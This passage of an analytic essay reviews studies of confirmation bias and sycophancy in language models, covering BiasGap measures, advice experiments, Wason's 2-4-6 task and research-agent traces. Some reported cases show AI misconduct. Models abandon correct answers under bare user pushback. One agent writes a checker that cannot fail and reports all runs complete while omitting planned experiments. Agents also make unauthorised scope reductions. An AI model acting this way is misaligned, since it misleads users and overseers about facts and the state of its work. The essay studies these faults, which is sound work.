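Here is a shortened example in the style of their sentence templates. The Zibber is a tool. Tools are generally made of titanium, titanium objects are generally heavy, and heavy objects are generally kept on the floor. Is the Zibber kept on the floor? By default the answer is "yes". New facts then arrive one at a time:

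| New fact | Effect on the claim | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The Zibber is made of titanium. | Strengthens it | Yes |
| The Zibber is red. | None | Yes |
| The Zibber is not heavy. | Weakens it | No |
| The Zibber is not sharp. | None | No |

After each fact, the model outputs whether the claim still holds ("yes", "no" or "unknown") and how the fact affected it. The last fact in the table sounds negative but changes nothing, because the chain from "tool" to "floor" is already broken. Llama 3.1 70B wrongly labelled 84% of such facts as weakening.

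The program finds the correct answers by following the chain from the object to the claim. Specific facts override general ones, and if two equally specific facts conflict, the answer is "unknown". Some conversations tell the model which of two experts is more reliable, then have the experts contradict each other. Others test inheritance, where a category passes its properties down to its subcategories unless something blocks them. The full set has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions. The chains in default reasoning have 5 to 20 steps.

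Invented names could make the task unnaturally hard, so Sadhu and colleagues also tested seven models on matched conversations with real object names. Accuracy on default reasoning changed by less than five percentage points for every model.

### Scores after confirming and contrary evidence

The main measure, the BiasGap, is how much lower a model's accuracy is with contrary evidence than with confirming evidence after it has answered "yes". Sadhu and colleagues use the model's own previous answer, even when it was wrong, because they are testing whether the model sticks to it.

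They also report an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (right after confirming × wrong after contrary) / (wrong after confirming × right after contrary)

This is the odds of a correct answer after confirming evidence divided by the odds of one after contrary evidence. A value of 1 means no difference. GPT-5.1 was right 97.0% of the time after confirming evidence (odds of about 32) and 3.5% of the time after contrary evidence (odds of about 0.036), which gives a ratio of 891. These are some of the results on default reasoning:

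| Model | Right after confirming evidence | Right after contrary evidence | BiasGap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.94 | 891 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.67 | 93 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.67 | 26.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.09 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 95.0% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.01 | 1.1 |
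| Gemma 4 26B | 95.4% | 96.1% | −0.01 | 0.8 |

The odds ratio is easy to misread. Gemma 31B and Gemma 12B have nearly the same gap, but the odds ratio is 18 for the larger model and 2.9 for the smaller. The larger model made almost no mistakes after confirming evidence, and the formula divides by those mistakes. A large ratio may therefore reflect near-perfect performance after confirming evidence as much as poor performance after contrary evidence.

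Extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, nearly eliminated Qwen's gap between accuracy after confirming evidence and accuracy after contrary evidence. Accuracy rose by 57 points after contrary evidence and fell by about 10 points after confirming evidence. The prompt told models to output only the answer word, so without extended thinking Qwen could not write out the steps of the chain before answering. Reasoning doesn't guarantee a small gap, since GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model and its gap was 0.67.

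### Some of the wrong answers may be "unknown"

GPT-5-mini labelled 95% of the contrary facts as weakening the claim, but after seeing these facts it gave the correct answer only 20% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that it recognised the evidence but failed to revise its answer. Similarly, some data-analysis agents noticed that a gene was missing and chose it anyway.

A more charitable explanation is that "unknown" is a sensible answer. If the Zibber isn't heavy, the reason to think it is kept on the floor no longer holds, but a light tool could be there for some other reason. "Unknown" is also consistent with saying that the fact weakens the conclusion. The benchmark's correct answer is "no", so "unknown" counts as a mistake, even though a model that gives it has abandoned its earlier "yes".

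Two other results in the paper point this way. One is the anchoring rate. Among objects whose correct answer differs between the start and end of the questioning, this is the share for which the model's final answer was wrong and the same as its first. GPT-5-mini's rate on default reasoning was only 2%, which is hard to reconcile with a model that kept answering "yes" after four-fifths of the contrary facts. Even GPT-5.1, which was almost never right after contrary evidence, had a rate of 43%.

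The prompts may partly explain the large difference in results between the two kinds of reasoning. The inheritance prompt told models to answer "no" if something explicitly blocked the property and "unknown" if they couldn't tell. The default-reasoning prompt listed the three possible answers without defining them. After contrary evidence, GPT-5-mini was right 99.7% of the time on inheritance, and GPT-5.1 was right 71.2% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider variety of updates in default reasoning, which may also be part of the reason.

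This evidence is indirect because the anchoring rate does not account for anything between the first and last answers. Until someone counts how many of the wrong answers were "yes" and how many were "unknown", the 0.94 and 0.67 are better read as upper estimates of how often these models kept answering "yes".

### A preference for "yes"

Response bias can produce a large BiasGap by itself. A program that always printed "yes" would get the maximum score of 1 (100% minus 0%), and GPT-5.1's 97.0% and 3.5% come close to that.

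To separate response bias from attachment to the earlier answer, an evaluator needs conversations that start from "no" as well as from "yes", with evidence in each direction. The percentages below show how often three invented models would be right:

| Earlier answer | New evidence | Correct answer | Always says "yes" | Always repeats itself | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | For the claim | Yes | 100% | 100% | 95% |
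| Yes | Against it | No | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| No | Against it | No | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| No | For the claim | Yes | 100% | 0% | 60% |

The top two rows can't distinguish the model that always says "yes" from the one that always repeats itself. The bottom two rows distinguish them completely. If a, b, c and d are the accuracies in the four rows, from top to bottom, then

attachment to the earlier answer = (a + c − b − d) / 2

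preference for "yes" = (a + d − b − c) / 2

The first formula compares rows where the right answer repeats the earlier one with rows where it doesn't. The second compares rows where the right answer is "yes" with rows where it is "no". Their sum is a − b, the BiasGap. For the mixed model, 0.35 of the 0.55 BiasGap comes from attachment and 0.20 from a preference for "yes".

The published BiasGap can't be divided this way because Sadhu and colleagues sort each turn by the model's previous answer and the effect of the new fact, and their categories for a previous "no" include only facts with no effect. A "no" followed by strengthening evidence, as in the bottom row, goes into a leftover category that they exclude from the analysis.

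The researchers' conversations contain such cases. If the less reliable expert denies a claim and the more reliable one then confirms it, the correct answer changes from "no" back to "yes". The researchers could therefore fill in some of the bottom row from answers they already have. For GPT-5.1 there may be few usable answers, because it rarely moved to "no", and the questions on which it did may be unusually easy. An evaluator could avoid both problems by choosing "yes" or "no" at random and writing it into the conversation as the model's earlier answer.

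A pure preference for "yes" is unlikely to explain GPT-5.1's score, because the model was right about most of the contrary evidence on inheritance, where "yes" was also an option. A weaker preference could still explain part of the score.

Crossing the earlier answers with the evidence doesn't distinguish a model that fails to take in the new fact from one that reads it but gives it too little weight, since both repeat their earlier answers in all four rows. The question about whether each fact strengthened or weakened the claim should help tell them apart, but the answers turn out to be fragile.

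### Question order and random seeds

In the standard version, a model says whether the claim still holds before it says what the new fact did to it. Sadhu and colleagues reversed the two questions for six models:

| Model | BiasGap, standard order | BiasGap, reversed | Contrary facts labelled "weakening", standard | Contrary facts labelled "weakening", reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | −0.01 | 0.26 | 73% | 29% |
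| Gemma 4 31B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 97% | 26% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.08 | 0.11 | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.31 | 67% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.82 | 80% | 41% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0% | 35% |

Gemma 4 26B was the only model that had appeared unbiased, but it showed a clear gap when the order of the questions was swapped. Sadhu and colleagues call its original score an artefact of the order, but the new score could equally be called an artefact, since neither order is the natural one. The comparison does establish that a BiasGap depends on both the model and the question format, so evaluators should report both orders. The gap stayed about the same or grew in all six models after the swap, so the standard order is unlikely to have created the effect.

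Reversing the order of the questions changed the labels more than the gaps. Sadhu and colleagues think many of the correct labels were rationalisations, because a model that has just answered "no" can easily guess that the last fact was weakening. That fits Gemma 4 31B, which usually answered "no", but it fits Qwen less well, because Qwen usually got the first question wrong. Qwen also recognised fewer of the confirming facts when the effect question came first (31%, down from 75%), so the reversed order may just have made that question harder. GPT-5-mini wasn't among the six models tested with the order reversed, so its 95% comes from only one order.

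Sadhu and colleagues also checked whether accuracy depended on the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. Changing the seed changes the objects, properties and facts in the conversations. They generated 20 sets of easy conversations with different seeds and tested eight models on each. About 95% of the variation in accuracy came from differences between models and types of reasoning, and very little came from the choice of seed.

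This shows that the accuracy scores are reliable, meaning a repeat would give nearly the same result, but not that they are valid measures of confirmation bias. The program that always prints "yes" would have a BiasGap of 1 on all 20 sets. Each set also uses the same templates and the same rule about when "no" is correct, so any flaw in those affects every set. The check also covered only accuracy, not the BiasGap itself.

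### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested a model's attachment to its first answer more directly. They asked it latitude questions twice, and on the second attempt they either showed or hid its first answer. They also gave it advice that agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. They attributed the advice to a fictional language model, so they could set its stated accuracy on such questions anywhere from 50% to 100%.

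Unlike DERELAB, this design supplies the likelihood ratio, which follows from the adviser's stated accuracy. If an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the ratio for the model's answer is 0.3 / 0.7, and Bayes' rule gives the correct new confidence. Kumaran and colleagues calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, after adjusting those probabilities to match its actual accuracy.

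When given opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its earlier answer 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice agreed or was blank. When the advice was blank, its confidence was about 0.21 too high on average if the answer was visible and almost exactly right if it was hidden.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma overreacted to opposing advice, which doesn't look like ordinary stubbornness. It changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required after opposing advice, but only 1.095 times as much after supporting advice. Suppose its confidence starts at 0.8 and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 0.63, so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 0.37, and it would switch.

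The excess is plainest when the advice is worthless. On a two-option question, an adviser with 50% accuracy is guessing, and its opinion should have no effect. Yet with the first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. With 60% accuracy the threshold was 0.92, and with 70% it was 0.96. A Bayesian would switch only if its confidence were below the adviser's accuracy, so the last two thresholds should have been 0.60 and 0.70. (Some switches were chance, since the model's answers vary between runs.)

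In the terms of the earlier updating regression, Gemma gave contrary evidence more weight than confirming evidence, the reverse of confirmation bias. It overreacted to contrary advice even when its first answer was visible, by a factor of about 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the confidence boost from seeing that answer. This assumes that the boost is the same size with and without advice. If it is, seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence and opposing advice then lowered it too much, so Gemma's attachment to its answer didn't come from discounting that advice.

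The two errors largely cancelled. When Gemma's earlier answer was visible and the advice opposed it, the model's final confidence was on average only 0.086 above the Bayesian figure. Most chat systems keep earlier answers visible, and a test that did the same would have shown only a slight tendency to stick with the earlier answer, without revealing either error.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model was copying its earlier answer without rereading the question. They gave it a trivial task, picking the even number from a pair, and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when that answer was wrong and 8.8% of the time when it was right. If the model had been copying blindly, the two rates would have been similar. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, even though it hadn't given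 that answer and could do the task perfectly.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less when they could see their earlier answers. GPT-4o gave too much weight to opposing advice too, but the researchers couldn't check this for o1-preview because they had no access to its probabilities. All of these models are now old. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all. In a test that used only bad advice, this would look like perfect resistance to pressure.

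### Giving way without evidence

Advice from a model with 90% accuracy is evidence, but users often offer much less, such as "I don't think that's right". *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that earlier advice-giving studies never challenge the model without also asserting an answer. It tests eleven commercial models by replaying a conversation with one of nine lines of pushback, or with that line deleted to measure how often the answer would have changed anyway. The models then give their final answer as a free restatement, a yes/no reply or a forced choice, which helps distinguish a changed answer from a tendency to say "yes".

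A study by UNESCO and University College London, released in November 2026, tested how models respond to mild disagreement about climate science. The researchers asked 15 models neutral questions, and the models answered about 90% correctly. When the researchers then disputed the answers or put forward plausible fabrications, some models agreed with claims they had been given, for example that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change.

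News outlets have reported the study's best-known figure in incompatible ways. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* quotes the report's statement that eight times out of ten "models pivoted at the very first sign that the user mildly disagreed", which doesn't specify what was counted. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* reports that eight out of ten models changed their responses. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* reports that, of the cases in which a model moved to a wrong answer, eight out of ten took one challenge and the rest took more.

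The last version fits the reported accuracy figures best. If models had abandoned 80% of their correct answers at the first objection, accuracy would have fallen from about 90% to about 18%. IBTimes UK reports a fall of 31 to 35 percentage points after repeated challenges, so the models lost between roughly a third and two-fifths of their correct answers. It is plausible that 80% of those losses came at the first mild disagreement. This reasoning assumes that the figures describe the same questions and that few models returned to the right answer. Losing a third of correct answers to a user who offers no argument is still a serious fault, but a much smaller one than the headlines imply.

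Longer arguments give a model more chances to give in. *SPINE* (2026) measures how often models give in, which it calls collapse, at five-turn intervals under sustained pressure. The rate rises with the number of turns for every model. Collapses are counted cumulatively, so some rise is nearly guaranteed, and its speed is more informative. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest overall rates among the commercial models. The paper treats a collapse as sycophancy only if the model first stated the correct position.

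Faulty questions can also make a good response look like sycophancy. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) tests models on a benchmark of 600 multiple-choice questions, showing the model its own first answer and one message of feedback each time. After the original evaluation, 45 of the questions needed repairs because their options were ambiguous or duplicated. A model that changed its answer on one of those questions might have been right to reconsider.

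### Pairing sound evidence with empty disagreement

An evaluator needs to give the same model both sound evidence and unsupported disagreement, because each test rewards a fault that the other would expose. A model that never changes its mind would do perfectly on the climate test, and one that always changes it would do well after contrary evidence in DERELAB.

Take the patient with a cough and a fever again. The model puts pneumonia at 0.9, and a clear X-ray should lower that to 0.6. The user is a layperson whose bare disagreement carries no information. The evaluator runs the case four times, with and without the X-ray and with and without the disagreement. The figures for the three faulty models are invented:

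| What the user sends | Correct probability | Gives way to both | Resists both | Follows only the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral request to answer again | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "I don't think that's right" | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| A clear X-ray | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.58 |

Only the bare disagreement reveals that the model that changes its answer in both cases is sycophantic, while detecting the stubbornness of the model that never changes its answer requires the X-ray. The model that changes its answer only when the user disagrees has both faults, but it looks almost ideal if the X-ray always comes with an objection. People usually object when they present contrary evidence in conversation, so a test built from realistic dialogues could easily miss both faults.

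The neutral request is a control, because some models change their answers whenever anyone asks again. Subtracting the rate of changed answers after the neutral request from the rate after each of the other messages leaves the part due to the evidence or the objection. The messages should otherwise match in length and tone, so that an X-ray report doesn't change the model's answer just because it is long and confident.

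If the user might be a radiologist, "I don't think that's right" is evidence, and it is reasonable for the model to lower its probability a little. To remove that evidence, the evaluator can state that the user has no medical training or, as Kumaran and colleagues did, use an adviser whose stated accuracy is no better than chance. The evaluator can then raise the stated accuracy step by step, which strengthens the evidence without changing anything else in the message. A good model should ignore the adviser at 50%, accept the adviser's answer at 100%, and in between adjust its probability by the amount that Bayes' rule gives.

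## Whether a model looks for evidence against its hypothesis

In the experiments so far, the evaluator supplied the contrary evidence. A model that chooses its own tests may never see any, like the agent that doesn't order the chest X-ray. An evaluator has to look at which tests the model picks to detect this.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In 1960, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. They tried to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and an experimenter told them whether each set fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses that the numbers must rise by two, and tries 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, will hear "yes" both times and grow more confident in a wrong answer.

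Participants could announce a rule at any time. If they were wrong, they could continue until they gave up or 45 minutes had passed. Only six got the rule right on their first announcement, but 21 eventually found it.

Participants also wrote down their reason for each triple, which allowed Wason to infer what they were guessing at the time. A compatible test is a triple that fits the current guess, and an incompatible test is one that doesn't. Wason's measure compares the two:

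ratio = incompatible tests / compatible tests

A low ratio is the usual sign of confirmation bias in this task. Jhaveri and colleagues report that the ratio averaged 1.79 for people whose first announcement was right and 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong. Among the people who were wrong at first, the ratio was 0.50 for those who succeeded on their second announcement and 0.19 for those who failed again.

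### The same game with language models

Jhaveri and colleagues turned the task into a game for language models with 16 hidden rules, such as "all odd" or "descending". The rules come in groups of four, and each starting triple fits all four rules in its group, so that triple alone doesn't identify the rule. The model alternates between stating a guess and testing a triple for 45 turns. It gets feedback on whether each triple fits, but not on its guesses. The researchers ran 80 games for each model and counted a game as solved if any guess matched the hidden rule.

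To calculate the ratio, they had another language model translate each guess into a short program that tested whether the next triple fitted the guess. A person checked 200 of these results and agreed with 197.

In one example game, the starting triple is (12, −36, −36) and the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even. The model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tries (2, 4, 4) and (4, 6, 6), gets a "yes" each time and repeats its guess.

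The study covered eleven configurations, five without extended reasoning ("thinking") and six with it. Three Qwen3 models appear in both groups. With a plain prompt, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every configuration ran more tests that were compatible with its hypothesis than tests that were incompatible with it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

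The researchers then tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. "Dual-Goal" asks for two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all others, called MED. The model receives "DAX" or "MED" in place of "yes" or "no", so a triple that doesn't fit one rule is an example of the other.

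Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six configurations with thinking. Across all eleven configurations, success rose from about 32% to 39%. Without thinking, Think-in-Opposites raised success by an average of 6 percentage points, while Dual-Goal lowered it by 6. The largest drop with Dual-Goal was for Qwen3-32B, from 33% to 10%.

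The gains may not have come from better tests. The Think-in-Opposites prompt also includes advice on interpreting results: if the opposite triple still fits, the feature is probably irrelevant. A model could benefit from that advice without choosing better triples. Most of the thinking models also wrote more per turn under the new prompts, although QwQ-32B wrote less with Think-in-Opposites and still improved from 50% to 59%.

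### When compatible tests are the right ones

Jhaveri and colleagues mention that the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected to Wason's measure in 1987 because a compatible test can also refute a guess, if the answer is "no". Whether a "no" is possible depends on how the guess relates to the hidden rule.

Suppose the guess is "rises by two" and the rule is "rises", as in Wason's experiment. Every triple that rises by two also rises, so every test that fits the guess gets a "yes" and none can refute it. A test that doesn't fit the guess, such as 1-5-9, also gets a "yes", which shows that the guess is too narrow.

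If the guess is instead "rises" and the rule is "rises by two", every incompatible test, such as 9-5-1, gets a "no", as the guess predicts. Only a compatible test can refute the guess. For example, 1-5-9 rises but gets a "no". The best tester would therefore run only compatible tests and have a ratio of zero, which counts as the worst possible bias on Wason's measure.

The ratio therefore measures bias only if hidden rules tend to be broader than guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their rules are generally broad, but the rules vary widely. Their games use whole numbers from −99 to 100, which gives 8 million possible triples. "At least one odd" fits 87.5% of them, while "all cube numbers" fits only 729. For the rule "all end with 1", one starting triple is −1, −21, −81. A model that guesses "all odd" from this triple can refute its guess only with a compatible test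 such as 3-5-7.

A better measure would ask how much each test can reveal. Suppose that after seeing 2-4-6 a model considers four rules equally likely: "rises by two", "all even", "rises" and "all positive". Its current guess is "rises by two". The table shows how many of the four rules would remain, on average, after each test:

| Test | Type | Rules that predict "yes" | Average number of rules left |
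|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Compatible | All four | 4 |
| 1, 3, 5 | Compatible | All except "all even" | 2.5 |
| 6, 4, 2 | Incompatible | "All even" and "all positive" | 2 |
| −1, −3, −5 | Incompatible | None | 4 |

The compatible test (1, 3, 5) is nearly as useful as the best incompatible one, while the incompatible test (−1, −3, −5) provides no information. The second test would still improve the model's score on Wason's ratio.

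This calculation needs a list of plausible rules, which Jhaveri and colleagues gave models in a shorter version of the game. They also told the models that every rule on the list was equally likely. In this version, Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for Qwen3-14B (from 0.87 to 1.91) and Qwen3-32B (from 1.00 to 2.05), but the success rate stayed at 79% for the 14B model and rose only from 77% to 79% for the 32B model. The researchers attributed this to the easier task, which left less room for improvement. Many of the extra incompatible tests may also have provided little information.

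### Does a higher ratio go with success?

Across combinations of model and prompt, Jhaveri and colleagues found that a higher ratio went with more success, both with thinking and without it. But their results for the three models that they ran both ways, with the plain prompt, go in the opposite direction:

| Model | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Ratio without thinking | Ratio with thinking |
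|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

All three models solved more games with thinking turned on, but their ratios fell by more than half. If we take the ratios at face value, thinking made the models both more biased and more successful. They may have chosen more informative compatible tests or drawn better conclusions from the answers, but we can't tell which from the ratio. Jhaveri and colleagues note that the gains from thinking didn't come from reduced confirmation bias.

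The correlation across models makes the ratio somewhat useful for predicting which configurations will do well at this game, but it can't show that a low ratio causes failure. A more capable model may both make better guesses and try a wider variety of triples, so the ratio and the success rate would rise together even if neither affected the other. Many of the data points also come from runs with the special prompts, which could have changed the ratio and the success rate separately.

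The researchers pool the tests from all games, so the overall ratio mostly reflects unsolved games, which contribute all 45 tests each. A solved game contributes only the tests before the first correct guess. For Qwen3-32B with thinking, the ratio was 0.24 in solved games, 0.13 in unsolved ones and 0.14 overall. Four of the six thinking configurations had a higher ratio in the games they solved, as we would expect from Wason's participants. The other two, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, had a lower one.

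The guess a model states at a given point in a game can also vary. When the researchers had Qwen3-8B state its guess again from the same point, the new guess matched the original 82% of the time. Some tests that the ratio counts as compatible might therefore have been incompatible with another guess the model could have stated.

### Training a model to try opposites

Jhaveri and colleagues tried to fine-tune a model to test its guesses well without a special prompt. They had a teacher model play 1,600 games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then trained a student model to reproduce the teacher's 72,000 test turns when given only the plain prompt. They kept the teacher's unsuccessful games in the training data because they wanted the student to learn how to choose tests rather than how to guess these particular rules. The final evaluation used new hidden rules.

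| Student | Training data | Success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Its own games with Think-in-Opposites | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B's games with the plain prompt | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B's games with Think-in-Opposites | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | Its own games with Think-in-Opposites | 0.64 | 0.33 |

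Training on the larger model's ordinary games doubled the small model's success without a statistically significant change in its ratio. Much of the improvement in the fourth row may therefore come from imitating a stronger player. The last row is better evidence for the method, because Qwen3-32B learned from its own games and still gained 22 points. The small model's gain from its own games was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

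The researchers then looked for the same habit in a different game, the Blicket test, which psychologists designed to study causal reasoning in children. A machine turns on depending on which objects are on top of it. The model has to find out which objects matter and whether turning the machine on takes at least one of them, all of them or exactly one. After Qwen3-32B was trained on the number game alone, its success rate on the Blicket test rose from 57% to 77%. The untrained model reached 86% with a Think-in-Opposites prompt. Qwen3-8B barely improved after training, from 32% to 34%.

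The last transfer test used difficult competition mathematics. When a model got a problem wrong, the researchers told it so and let it try again, up to five times. The trained Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the problems from AIME 2025, compared with 33% for the untrained version. On a harder set called Beyond AIME, training raised the share solved from 30% to 40%. Qwen3-32B's gains were small and not significant.

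I would be cautious about calling this a reduction in confirmation bias. The model doesn't have to look for contrary evidence, since the researchers supply it after every mistake. A problem also counts as solved if any of the six attempts is right, so a model that simply varied its answers more would score higher.

### How research agents handle their results

In scientific work, an agent may have dozens of tools and no short list of possible answers. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in eight scientific areas. Some tasks mainly required carrying out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others, such as identifying an unknown compound, required forming and testing hypotheses.

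To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers sampled traces, the records of what each agent wrote, did and observed. Sonnet 4.5 labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence and judgments in each trace, then added links between them, for example from a test to the evidence it produced. The researchers defined good and bad reasoning as patterns in these links, such as an untested claim, which is a hypothesis with no link to any test.

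| Pattern | Share of traces with at least one case |
|---|---|
| The agent collected evidence and didn't use it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| It revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 26% |
| It ran several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

In 71% of traces, the agent never revised a hypothesis at all.

The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it doesn't mean that agents kept three-quarters of their refuted hypotheses. A separate pattern, in which the agent left a contradiction unresolved, is much closer to confirmation bias. It appeared in 23% of Sonnet 4.5's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Sonnet more often revised a hypothesis after a refutation, which it did in 41% of its traces.

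In one trace, Sonnet left a contradiction unresolved. It was trying to identify a compound and suspected an isopropyl ester. It simulated that molecule's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from only three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations can have errors.

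The 68% figure for unused evidence is a poor measure of confirmation bias because it counts any result the agent didn't use, whether or not that result contradicted its hypothesis. In another trace, Sonnet obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the correct one, then guessed structures one at a time without consulting the list. This was careless, but the list didn't contradict anything the agent believed.

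Longer traces are also more likely to contain at least one unused result. If an agent overlooks 5% of its results at random, 40% of traces with 10 results will contain one, as will 79% of traces with 30 results. This could help explain why Sonnet, the best-performing model and the one that used its tools most, had unused evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. Agents also had a budget of 20 to 40 model calls per task, so they couldn't follow up on everything.

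### How reliable is the coding?

Three experts reviewed Sonnet's labels on 25 traces and agreed with one another on 92.6% of the labels. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.067 (1 is perfect agreement).

Both figures can be true because the experts marked nearly every label as correct. If two reviewers each approve 96% of labels at random, they will agree about 92% of the time. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted measure that effectively sets chance agreement at 50% and gives 0.853. The experts seem to agree that most labels are right, but the low kappa means they showed little agreement about which ones are wrong.

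A bigger problem is that several of the faults are recorded when a link is missing. Sonnet was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure about, and it read each trace in short overlapping sections, so it could miss a connection between distant steps. Each missed link can make an agent look as if it ignored evidence or never tested a claim. The experts' agreement seems to cover only the labels and links that Sonnet produced, in which case it doesn't measure how many links Sonnet missed. An agent may also use a result without writing that it did. The rates for unused evidence and untested claims are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The rate for contradictions is less affected because Sonnet had to find explicit text for each contradiction, though it could still have missed a later revision.

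### Checks that can't fail

More recent agents still have trouble checking their own work. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions for a successful follow-up. Nine agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each attempted all 15, and none of the 135 resulting papers met every condition.

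The researchers inspected 64 submissions by hand to find out why. They found "lenient self-verification" in 58, "insufficient backtracking" in 34 and unauthorised reductions in the scope of the work in 21. (They describe the 64 as a sample of 105 submissions, which doesn't match the total of 135.)

One reported example of lenient self-verification has the same flaw as a test that fits the hypothesis and can only get a "yes". Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checker that took its list of expected runs from the launch program instead of the original plan. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, but it could not have detected any planned experiment missing from the launch program.

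But the 58 submissions can't all count as cases of confirmation bias. The category combines checks that were too limited with cases in which an agent accepted a result despite contradictory evidence, and Lee and colleagues don't give separate totals. Insufficient backtracking is even less like confirmation bias. In their example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave up on improving its method too early, but it didn't dismiss the contrary evidence. It recognised that the method had missed the scientists' targets and reported the shortcomings in its paper.

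One possible cause is that scientific papers rarely describe failed ideas. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that models trained on the published record can't learn from it how and when to abandon a hypothesis. This is plausible, but neither of these studies of research agents compares models trained with and without records of failure.

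### Confident hypotheses that survive

Evaluators wouldn't have to infer an agent's beliefs from a trace if the agent had to record them. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built a system that requires this, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which they describe in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. The agent gives each new hypothesis a starting probability and can change it only by attaching evidence that passes a validation check. The agent can mark a hypothesis supported once its probability reaches 0.8 and refuted once it falls to 0.2.

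They tested the system with GPT-5.5 on three questions about which crystal structures a simulation model favors for different compounds, and why. The agent did sometimes revise its probability estimates. It gave one textbook explanation a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58 and lowered that to 0.18.

Takahara and Mizoguchi also ran an ordinary planning agent on the same problem, and it made no explicit belief updates. This comparison provides little evidence about bias, because only the other agent had a tool for recording beliefs. The planning agent may have changed its hypothesis without writing down a probability.

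Every hypothesis to which the agent initially gave a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough to overturn them.

The first reading is more plausible than it might seem, because many of the agent's hypotheses were refinements or combinations of earlier ones that had already survived some tests. Completely new hypotheses started at 0.35 on average, refined ones at 0.70 and merged ones at 0.81. But the average merged hypothesis therefore started above the threshold for "supported", so it needed no further evidence in its favour as long as it stayed above that threshold.

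Probability gives a rough way to choose between the two readings. Of ten independent hypotheses, each with a 0.8 probability of being true, two will be false on average, and all ten will be true only about 11% of the time. If an agent's confident hypotheses keep surviving more often than its probabilities predict, either its starting probabilities are too low or its tests are too weak. But hypotheses from the same project aren't independent, because they share data and assumptions, so an evaluator would need results from many separate projects.

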